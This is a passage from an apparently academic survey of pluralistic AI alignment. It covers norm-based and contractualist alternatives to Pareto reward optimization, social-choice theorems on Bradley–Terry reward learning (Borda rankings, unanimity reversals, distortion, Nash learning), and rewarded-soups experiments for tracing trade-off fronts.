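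Zhi-Xuan and colleagues next argue that some values may be incomparable. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred dollars for moving should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A single reward can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and if two numbers aren't equal, one is higher.

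This objection is stronger against a single reward than against the Pareto approach. With separate rewards for freedom and security, neither option dominates the other, and the extra hundred dollars doesn't change that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend vector-valued rewards (lists of separate scores) as one way to show that a choice is hard. But the problem returns if each group of people has a single reward, because that reward sets one exchange rate between freedom and security for everyone in the group.

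Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that all its stakeholders could agree on. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user without harming other people, and when a choice is hard, it should help the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. The assistant still has to learn what its user wants, but as information it needs to do its job. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment, not as its final standard.

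Norms have practical advantages too. People can agree that an assistant shouldn't help with fraud without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. A list of norms is also much shorter than a description of everybody's preferences, so more people can debate it.

### Claims and reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel reached a similar position by asking what could justify an AI system's behaviour to people with different moral beliefs. He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, which doesn't require finding the true moral theory. One of his suggestions was to have people choose principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

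In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea of alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They criticise two common targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither target gives a system enough guidance when it deals with several parties in many settings, or explains why the people affected should accept what the system does. They propose that a system should follow principles that come out of a fair process, because such principles can be justified publicly to people who disagree about what is valuable.

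Their account considers four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report to which both contributed, counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at another's expense, for instance by manipulating users to serve the developer's goals. Society includes people who never use the system, so their claims count even if nobody has collected preference comparisons from them.

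A claim differs from a reward score because its strength depends on the reason behind it. Suppose an AI system schedules appointments at a clinic and two patients want the last one. One is in severe pain, and the other cares a great deal about getting a routine check-up done before a holiday. A reward model could give the second patient the higher score, because scores reflect how people choose, but the first patient has the stronger claim. Other people can also examine the reason for a claim and reject it. If the first patient turns out to have exaggerated the pain, the claim becomes weaker, even though the patient wants the appointment as much as ever.

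*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from AI-Humanity, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and gives this as a reason to build some randomness into automated decisions. This view is close to Diamond's argument for the coin toss.

A system can also violate someone's claim without lowering anyone's score. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good insurance policies because its developer earns a commission on it. The user is no worse off, but the assistant has misled them about whose interests it was serving. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of assistants that people come to rely on have duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as a trustee does, and that a developer can breach these duties without harming the user. If the rewards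 measure only how good the insurance is, this assistant and an honest one get the same rewards, so Pareto optimality doesn't favour the honest one.

A developer could respond by adding a reward for loyalty, which may be a sensible way to train the assistant, but somebody must first decide that users have a claim to loyalty and what it requires. The reward reflects this moral judgment and can't replace it. An account based on claims is also incomplete. Lange's duties hold between one user and one developer, and he leaves aside conflicts between users' interests, where a developer most needs a rule for choosing.

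### Constraints and the front

Perhaps some requirements should not be traded off at all. If a developer adds helpfulness and safety scores with equal weights, an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for safety beats one that scores 5 for each. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously*, object that enough helpfulness can therefore make up for a severe safety violation. They want a minimum for each value, with trade-offs only among options that meet every minimum. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, another 2026 position paper, also distinguishes objectives that a system may trade off from constraints that stay fixed, and proposes letting users adjust the objectives after training.

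Kazeev and Phan are more specific about what the constraints should be. They want AI developers to commit to a non-negotiable floor, in which competence is the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a customer testimonial. It also may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even one that would make the patient more likely to finish treatment. Above the floor, they accept wide variation in language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values.

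The running example shows how a constraint changes the Pareto front. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are two kinds of readers and group 3 consists of writers. A, B and C are models that reproduce the writers' stories without permission, and D is a model that doesn't. The rewards are still (10, 0, 1) for A, (0, 10, 1) for B, (4, 4, 1) for C and (3, 3, 9) for D.

| Constraint | Options left | Front for the readers only | Front for all three groups |
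|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| At least 3 for each group of readers | C, D | C | C, D |
| No copying without permission | D | D | D |

As before, a developer who counts only the readers discards D, and giving the writers a reward merely adds D to the Pareto front. A rule against copying leaves D as the only option, even if the writers have no reward. So a norm can protect people whom the reward set leaves out, if somebody thinks of it.

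A constraint can also add options to the front. If C were the only model that copied, the rule would remove C, and D would join A and B on the readers' front because no remaining model would dominate it. The developer therefore has to apply the constraint before computing the front. A developer who computes the unconstrained front and then deletes the forbidden points may miss the best permissible option.

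Writers can give permission, perhaps in exchange for payment, so their veto need not block a deal that everybody wants. Kazeev and Phan's floor, by contrast, forbids the comforting lie even if the patient wants it, it would work and nobody else objects. An honest system is then worse than a dishonest one by the preferences of everyone involved. This is the same kind of conflict as Sen's liberal paradox. A defender of the floor could say that forbidden options don't count as available, but then something other than the Pareto criterion must determine which options to forbid.

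### Who sets the constraint

Kazeev and Phan defend their floor by pointing to standards outside people's preferences. A developer can compare a model's forecasts with what happened, and can check whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities. These tests can show whether a model is accurate or honest, but not that accuracy and honesty belong in the floor while kindness or privacy, for example, doesn't. The boundary between floor and objective is also a choice. The paper's conference abstract lists competence alongside accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, while the full version treats competence as the objective and the other three as constraints on it.

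Kazeev and Phan admit that the strictness of the constraints is a compromise. They think users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so they aim for a standard of integrity higher than society's but not absolute. In practice, market pressure would then partly determine how much spin is allowed. Governments would also have influence. For example, European law gives people a right to have some information about themselves removed from search results, which Kazeev and Phan regard as legally required incompleteness. They want developers to comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where they can. If a government requires a model to assert something false, they see no way to comply without violating the floor.

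Gabriel instead proposes looking for constraints that people with different beliefs already share. DeepMind (2020) suggested human rights as a starting point, since they have wide international support and can be justified in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, although not everyone accepts them. Another option is to ask the public, as some companies have done when writing rules for their models.

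Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiation would only endorse the values of whoever takes part. That is a danger if a corrupt majority negotiates over bribery. But a floor that researchers write themselves carries the same danger, and a negotiation at least gives other people a chance to object.

### Disagreement about norms

A defender of the Pareto approach can reply that appealing to norms only replaces disagreement about which answers people like with disagreement about copyright, honesty and safety. Somebody must still choose between people's views.

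There is good evidence that general principles don't settle many cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that, in a substantial portion of the comparisons developers use to train models on stated principles, the principles either conflicted or favoured neither answer. Two people who agree that an assistant should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell a grieving parent.

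Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, give a more formal argument. They assign each group the set of actions it finds morally acceptable in a given situation. If no action is in every group's set and the system isn't allowed to refuse, no policy can be acceptable to everyone. This is plainly true, but groups can disagree and still have an acceptable action in common. For example, two groups may disagree about whether jokes are acceptable at a funeral while both accepting a short, respectful speech. Habib and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that one group's objection to one action is enough to rule out a policy acceptable to everyone.

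They also show that it can be impossible to guarantee every group a minimum. Suppose each group values its favourite action at 1 and every other group's favourite at 0.1, and needs an average of at least 0.4. With three groups, a system that chooses each favourite a third of the time gives every group exactly 0.4. With four groups, choosing each favourite equally often gives each group only 0.325. No other mixture of the favourites would satisfy all four groups, because each action provides a total value of 1.3 across the groups and they need 1.6. The Pareto criterion doesn't help choose between these mixtures either, since none dominates another.

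Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people don't need to agree if each can have their own system and its effects on others are small. That doesn't help with shared systems like Critch's household robot. Where no agreement exists, they suggest following the norms that people would agree to. This would take much less effort than constant negotiation, but it has the same weakness as the contract between Prude and Lewd, since a developer who predicts consent hasn't obtained it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts a proposal to have AI systems model people's objections in advance with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demand for actual discussion with the people affected. It also cites evidence that language models' simulations of such discussions still fall short on contested ethical questions.

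A more promising answer is that people can agree about cases without agreeing about principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that people choose principles and that a language model then generate difficult cases to test them. When people who started from different principles choose the same answer, the system can use that case as a guide to similar ones. This is hard to reconcile with Mongin's suspicion of people who agree for different reasons, but Mongin's best examples involve beliefs that can't all be true, such as Alice's and Bob's about the cake. A religious person and a secular person can both be right that an assistant shouldn't help with blackmail, so their agreement seems much more secure.

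The reply is right that contractualists need a rule for when agreement fails, and that if they vote on norms they will face the same theorems as anyone else who combines rankings. But this doesn't make rewards the right input. A vote on whether a model may copy stories at least records people's judgments on the relevant question, unlike a survey of how much they would enjoy the stories.

### Constraints as objectives with absolute priority

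A constraint can also be written as another objective. The developer could score safety separately and give it lexicographic priority, so that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any loss of helpfulness. The result is always on the Pareto front. No option is safer than the chosen one, so an option that dominated it would have to be equally safe and more helpful, and the developer would have chosen that option instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that a list of rewards can be turned into a lexicographic ordering or a constrained problem.

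Giving safety absolute (lexicographic) priority is often much stricter than limiting expected risk. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer 10 times in 100,000 and is useful 90% of the time, while another gives a dangerous answer 9 times in 100,000 and is useful 10% of the time. If safety has absolute priority, the developer must choose the second model. With a limit of 20 dangerous answers in 100,000, the developer can choose the first. Bao and colleagues mention the two rules almost interchangeably, but these rules can lead to very different systems.

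The developer can fix this by scoring safety as 1 if a model stays within the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and giving that score absolute priority. This reproduces the constraint whenever at least one option meets it. However, the Pareto front doesn't reflect that priority. A model that breaks the limit can still be on the front if it is more helpful than every safe model. A developer who tries to cover the whole front would then build the unsafe model and offer it as one of the settings.

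The reply therefore shows that Pareto methods can handle constraints, which is useful for engineers. But the developer still has to set those constraints by deciding which objective comes first and where its limit lies.

### Seeing what a constraint costs

The best defense of the Pareto approach may be that it keeps trade-offs visible. A constraint can hide a sacrifice by making it look as though there was no alternative. If a company announces only that its model meets a safety standard, outsiders can't tell whether a slightly looser standard would have made the model far more useful. Sorensen and colleagues want developers to publish every score for a similar reason.

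In the example of readers and writers, comparing the fronts with and without the rule against copying shows how much readers lose under the rule. Moving from C to D lowers the reward of each group of readers from 4 to 3, and moving from A to D lowers group 1's reward from 10 to 3. Supporters of the rule ought to know these figures, which opponents need in order to argue against it. A contractualist also has reason to want them, because it is hard to judge whether an objection to a principle is reasonable without knowing how much the people who object would lose under it.

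However, the comparison includes only gains and losses that have rewards. If the developer hasn't measured the writers' interests, it shows what the readers lose but not that the writers gain 8 points, so publishing it could make a good rule look purely harmful. The comparison also leaves out why the writers' permission should matter. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* makes a related case for principles, which are easier for the public to understand and evaluate than a large dataset of individual choices. A developer could publish the principles with the comparison, giving the reason for each constraint next to the measured losses and saying whose gains and losses nobody has measured.

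## Mathematical results on rewards learned from human comparisons

A comparison of trade-offs is only as good as the scores in it. Developers can't observe directly what people want, so any Pareto front they compute is a front over proxy rewards. Suppose a developer is choosing between two options for two groups:

| Option | Proxy rewards | True utilities |
|---|---|---|
| X | (8, 8) | (3, 3) |
| Y | (7, 7) | (6, 6) |

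X has the higher proxy reward for both groups, so it dominates Y and the developer discards Y, even though both groups would be better off with Y. Covering the Pareto front doesn't help, because Y isn't on it and no choice of weights would select Y.

This couldn't happen if each proxy ranked the options in the same order as its group does. Without lotteries, dominance depends only on rankings, so the two fronts would be identical. With lotteries, the fronts could still differ, because dominance also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

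Requiring a wide margin gives some protection against wrong rankings. If the developer knows that no proxy is off by more than e points, and X's proxy leads Y's by more than 2e for every group, then X is better for everyone. Here X's proxies are 5 points too high, so e is at least 5, and X's 1-point lead does not justify discarding Y. A cautious developer would keep many options that narrowly lose on the proxies, which makes the front larger and the choice harder. In practice nobody knows e. Searching through many options also makes errors more likely to matter, since an option can have a high proxy either because people like it or because the reward model overrates it.

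### What a fitted reward ranks

If everyone shared one underlying reward and chose with the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough comparisons would recover that reward. When people disagree, fitting the model still gives each answer a number. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues explain what these numbers represent in an ideal case, where the developer has unlimited comparisons and can assign each answer any reward.

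At the best fit, no small change to one answer's reward can improve the predictions. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for every answer y,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of the share of people who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly drawn rival. The left-hand side averages the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it increases with r(y). So the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, as Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule does. The equation dates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

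Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, P, Q and R:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

R is the first choice of only 6 of the 23 voters, compared with 9 for Q and 8 for P. But R wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, Q wins 24 and P wins 20. R therefore has the highest Borda score and would get the highest reward, even though 13 voters prefer Q to R. If the developer first replaced each split vote with the majority's choice, P would beat Q, Q would beat R and R would beat P, so all three would get the same reward.

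Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The rule does respect unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, anyone who prefers y to another answer also prefers x to that answer, so x scores higher than y.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developer adds a copy of R, reworded so slightly that people choose between the two versions at random. Q now wins 37 of its 69 comparisons and R wins 36.5, so Q overtakes R, although nobody has changed their mind. If these 23 people are one group, and a second group prefers R to Q, then R dominated Q before the copy was added and no longer does. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers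 with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide when two answers count as similar.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model used in practice has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't fit each answer's score independently and instead calculates it from features of the answer. In the simplest version, the features come from a language model with its last layer removed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

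When the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the scores of different answers constrain each other. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, gives an example of five answers with the feature values (20, 0, 0), (0, 20, 0), (0, 10, 10), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). If the reward ranks the first answer above the second and the second above the third, the first feature must have a larger weight than the second, and the second a larger weight than the third. The reward must then rank the fifth answer above the fourth, regardless of which of those two people prefer.

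*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) proves that fitting a linear reward can reverse a preference that everybody shares. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and a wide range of similar methods. It holds even if everyone ranks all the answers, and even if each person's ranking could be described perfectly by a weighted sum of the same features.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two-thirds of people care only about how detailed an answer is, and the rest care only about how warm it is. Equal numbers of people compare a plain answer with each of three others:

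| Answer | Detail, relative to plain | Warmth, relative to plain | Share who prefer it to plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +100 | −100 | 2/3 |
| Longer | +200 | −100 | 2/3 |
| Polished | +1 | +1 | everyone |

In the first two comparisons, the long and longer answers should each score 0.69 above the plain one, since σ(0.69) is about 2/3. These two answers differ only in detail, so detail must have a weight of zero. The whole 0.69 must then come from warmth, which gets a weight of −0.0069 per point. As a result, the polished answer scores lower than the plain one.

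Including the third comparison moves the weights in the right direction, but the polished answer still scores 0.004 below the plain one. The best overall fit gives detail a weight of about 0.001 and warmth a weight of about −0.005, even though nobody dislikes warmth.

People who want detail will vote for 100 extra points of it as readily as for 200, and a linear model treats this as evidence that detail doesn't matter. The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two answers have nearly the same features. The difference can still be important, since a single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning and might barely change its features.

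Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. Their examples grow with the model, using 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2, and would need 112 for degree 10. Although each of these models fails on some example, a large enough model can avoid the failure in any particular one.

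A learned reward can misrank answers even when people don't disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy also consider a single person, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. For instance, suppose someone's utility is half of the first feature plus the second, and there are answers at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the person prefers the third answer to the second. If the length is limited to 1, the best fit to this person's comparisons gives weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The third answer then scores about −0.09, which is below the second. Giving each group its own reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward ranks answers as the group does. If two groups' rewards make the same mistake, the result is the case of X and Y.

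One remedy, from Ge and colleagues, is a different rule that fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most majority votes among those a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. Another remedy, from Hollender and Kraiczy, keeps the usual training and changes the data. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, even on pairs nobody has compared, if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require collecting more comparisons.

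These theorems show what can happen. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives evidence on how often it does, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Five people had ranked four statements on each question. On samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method that penalizes reversals more directly reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features. These percentages describe the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would do on new answers. Agreement among five people is also a much weaker kind of unanimity than agreement among everyone affected.

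### What the votes can't reveal

To use the sum, the Nash product or maximin, a developer has to learn how strongly people feel, not just how they rank the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a case where one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers have the same sum, but the first has a higher Nash product (2 × 2 rather than 3 × 1) and a higher minimum utility, so it is also better under maximin.

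As with the earlier blunt and gentle answers, one comparison per person gives a 50–50 vote. The vote would also be 50–50 if both answers gave everyone a reward of 2, in which case all three rules would be indifferent. Asking more people won't distinguish the two cases.

Even the sum of people's rewards can be impossible to work out from their votes. Suppose 32% of people prefer one answer by 4 points and 68% prefer another by 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group votes for its favourite 98% of the time and the second group 73% of the time. The vote is again about 50–50, but the first answer is better by 0.6 points on average. People who vote for their favourite nearly every time can't do so much more often, however strongly they prefer it.

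Two choices known to come from the same person contain information that two anonymous choices don't. Suppose everyone in the first example answers the same question twice, with independent noise. If they are all indifferent, each person's two choices match half the time. If half of them prefer one answer by one point and the rest prefer the other by one point, the choices match 61% of the time. This exact test is unrealistic because real people might remember their first choice.

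Halpern and colleagues report more general results for linear rewards. With one comparison per person, a developer can't tell which answer is better under an egalitarian rule. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is, and the developer could then optimize any welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose, can also help.

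*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that when groups conflict, no number of pooled comparisons is enough to determine both the groups' sizes and what each group wants. In one of its simulations, two groups had opposite preferences about five attributes, and a single model fitted to their pooled choices learned weights close to zero. The model's mean squared error was only 0.008 for the overall vote shares but 0.06 to 0.07 for each group's own choices, so a developer who checked only the overall fit would have missed the larger errors.

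The Pareto front can depend on information missing from the pooled votes. A 60–40 vote for x over y could come from a mild preference that everyone shares, in which case x dominates y, or from two firmly opposed groups, in which case neither dominates. The developer can't tell from the votes alone whether y belongs on the front.

The argument applies to data that don't record who made each comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues could look for groups with their maximin method because their data showed which choices came from the same person. Developers who want separate rewards for groups they can't identify in advance should therefore record who made each comparison, and collect more than one from each person.

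### How much welfare the missing information can cost

Since comparisons don't determine the best answer, the chosen one may be worse. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much worse using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of it.

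In this model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η measures how sharply people's choices respond to their utilities. At η = 4.6, a person would choose an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 about 1% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

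(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. To see why, take η = 4.6 and suppose that 1% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 99% get nothing from the special answer and 0.0043 from each of the others. Every vote between two answers is then about 50–50. No method can pick out the special answer, although its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

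Standard reward learning does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it always selects the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the expression above, which is of order η². The exact growth rate between these bounds remains open.

In practice developers do use a penalty, which makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, one of which most people love but the original model almost never gives. The penalty keeps the trained model from giving that answer much more often, so it mostly chooses between the other two. Most people slightly prefer the second answer to the third, but a tiny minority loves the third. Nearly all the comparisons are against the popular first answer, and the minority's votes give the third answer slightly more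 wins against it than the second gets. The third answer therefore gets a higher reward than the second, and the model gives it almost every time. In examples like this, the distortion grows exponentially with η. It can be unlimited if the developer chooses which pairs to compare in a sufficiently unbalanced way.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible distortion. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each answer so that, when a random person compares an answer drawn from the lottery with any given rival, the drawn answer is at least as likely to win as to lose.

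Among the 23 voters, P beats Q by 1 vote, Q beats R by 3, and R beats P by 7. The maximal lottery picks P with probability 3/11, Q with 7/11, and R, which standard reward learning would rank first, with only 1/11. Against P, for example, Q loses by 1 vote and R wins by 7, but the lottery picks Q seven times as often as R, so the two cancel out. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't disturb the lottery, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

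Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole language models. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any alternative at least half the time. To find one, it trains a model against opponents generated from versions of itself, without fitting a reward.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the lower bound that applies to every method. The trained policy at least ties with the best policy in the votes, so its distortion depends on how much utility can be lost in a tie. At η = 4.6, the probability of winning a vote changes by 1.15 per unit of utility when preferences are very mild, but by an average of only 0.49 per unit when they are as strong as possible. The distortion is the ratio of these two rates, 2.34. The upper bound for standard learning includes this factor twice.

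| Sharpness η | Nash learning | Upper bound for standard learning without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee for Nash learning also holds with a penalty for moving away from the original model, if the learned policy is compared with policies that stay equally close to that model. However, the guarantee is about the average person, and when there are only two answers, a maximal lottery still gives the minority's answer zero probability.

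### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorems allow any population, including very unlikely ones, and don't estimate how common the bad cases are. A distortion of 5 therefore doesn't mean that standard training usually achieves only a fifth of what it could.

The ratio can also make a small loss look large. In the example with the special answer, the best average utility is 0.01 and the alternative is 0.0043, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every answer gave everyone an extra 0.5, the same loss would produce a ratio of about 1.01. The loss matters a great deal to the 1% who get nothing instead of a perfect answer, but an average is a poor measure of what they lose.

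The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the original model, since nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared answers come from the original model, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

Estimates from real choices are milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship, a close relative of standard training, lost 26% of welfare on language model answers. This would correspond to a ratio of about 1.35, although they measured welfare from a different baseline. Nasipuri and colleagues found only 2.24% of unanimous preferences reversed.

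The bounds are optimistic in other respects. They assume unlimited comparisons, people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a model that can learn a separate best response to every prompt. Careless annotators and prompts unlike those in the data could add to the losses.

Low distortion does not guarantee that a policy is on the true Pareto front. If the best option gives two groups utilities of (10, 10) and a method picks one that gives them (9, 9), the ratio is only 1.11, but both groups would prefer the best option.

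## Training experiments that trace the front

A developer with accurate reward models would still have to find the models on the Pareto front. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, so nobody can list all the options the way we can in the running example. Since 2023, researchers have developed better ways to search for the front that also take much less compute. But they nearly always measure success with reward models, so their experiments show how well a method trades off scores, not whether it satisfies people who disagree.

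### Rewarded soups

The direct way to trace a front is to pick a weighting of the rewards, such as 70% completeness and 30% factuality, train a model to maximize that weighted sum, and repeat with other weightings. Eleven weightings require eleven training runs and produce eleven models to store. A small change in the weighting can also change the best model greatly, so a handful of runs may leave gaps in the front.

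In 2023 Rame and colleagues proposed a shortcut called rewarded soups, which has three steps:

1. Start with one model that already follows instructions, and train a separate copy of it for each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters in various proportions. If a parameter is 0.2 in the completeness copy and 0.6 in the factuality copy, a mixture of 75% and 25% sets it to 0.3.
3. Test several mixtures on sample questions and keep the one that suits the user best.

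A developer with two rewards now needs only two training runs, however many trade-offs they want to offer. Each mixture is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute.

It is surprising that averaging the copies' parameters works, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. It seems to work because the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

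Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that a mixture scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the copies' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. If one copy scores (8, 2) and the other (2, 8), an equal mixture should score at least (5, 5). The second is that for every point on the front, some mixture earns the same rewards.

Suppose a user's true reward is a non-negative weighted sum of the proxy rewards, such as 0.7 times completeness plus 0.3 times factuality. Then at least one of the best possible models for this user is on the front. If the second hypothesis holds, some mixture earns the same rewards as that model, so the mixture is also optimal for the user.

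The right mixture doesn't have to match the user's weights. Rame and colleagues work out a simple case in which each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own copy's parameters. If the second reward falls three times as fast as the first, a user who weights them equally should get a mixture of 25% and 75%. In a more realistic version, the rewards are more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and no single mixture may be optimal. If the two rewards' sensitivities to any parameter differ by at most a factor of 2, a user with equal weights loses at most about 3% of the gap between the two copies. With a factor of 10, the limit rises to about 17%. (These figures assume that the gap is the same for both rewards.)

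### Whom the lemma covers

The lemma is the closest thing in this literature to a guarantee for users, but it applies only to users who want some combination of what the proxies measure, so group 3 has no guarantee if only groups 1 and 2 have rewards.

It also excludes anyone who dislikes something that a proxy rewards. If the proxies are helpfulness and humour, a person who dislikes jokes has a negative weight on humour. The lowest weight the developer can set is zero, which trains a model to ignore humour rather than avoid it. Such people appear when researchers model individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a reward function to each annotator by combining a few shared ones, and its experiments allow some people negative weights on dimensions that others weight positively.

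A weighted sum also can't represent a firm requirement, such as that of an editor who rejects any summary containing an invented fact, however complete it is. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards can't represent every kind of preference. In their image-captioning experiments, mixtures still outperformed the separate copies on measures that weren't linear in the training rewards, so the method can help outside the lemma's conditions, but without the guarantee.

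### The LLaMA experiments

The language experiments used LLaMA-7b, a small model by current standards. To train it to summarize Reuters news stories and Reddit posts, Rame and colleagues used one reward model for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. One news story was about vigilantes in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The copy trained for completeness mentioned the killings, the suspected vampires, the UN and the US embassy, but ran out of space mid-sentence. The copy trained for faithfulness wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. Mixtures of the two copies produced summaries in between.

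They compared the fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

| Task | Rewarded soups | Separate run for each weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

In 2023, rewarded soups did slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit, with far fewer training runs.

None of the rewards represented a group of people. For technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training. One assistant experiment mixed four of these models. Trading them off is closer to combining four estimates of the same quality than to settling a dispute.

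The trade-off between the summary rewards may also have been mild. *Which Preferences to Train On?* later used a summary reward and a faithfulness reward on the same Reddit dataset and found that the two scores were almost independent, which left little trade-off to trace.

Rewarded soups work less well when rewards conflict more. In image captioning, separate runs beat the mixtures when one of the two rewards was an outlier that conflicted with the others. In image generation, adding a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality also worsened the results. Rame and colleagues expect weaker results for fully antagonistic rewards, because the copies' parameters move further apart. This matters for pluralism because a developer would most want the method to work for groups with opposed views.

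Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training leads to better-informed decisions, makes the process more transparent and fair, could help under-represented groups, and could limit "the cultural hegemony of a few individuals". The transparency claim is plausible, because a developer can show people the whole curve, but the fairness claim needs more support. A user can trade completeness against faithfulness but can't change how the reward models score either one, which depends on who labelled their training data. The experiments didn't measure how different groups fared, and no users chose a mixture.

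### Measuring a front with hypervolume

Most later work reports hypervolume (higher is better), the area, or volume with three or more rewards, that a set of models dominates above some reference point.

If the reference point in the running example is zero for every group, and only groups 1 and 2 have rewards, C dominates a square of area 4 × 4 = 16. A and B add nothing because each gives one group zero, although they would add area with a lower reference point. D adds nothing either, because its 3 × 3 square lies inside C's. If group 3 also has a reward, C's volume is 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 and D's is 3 × 3 × 9 = 81. They overlap by 9, so including D raises the hypervolume from 16 to 88.

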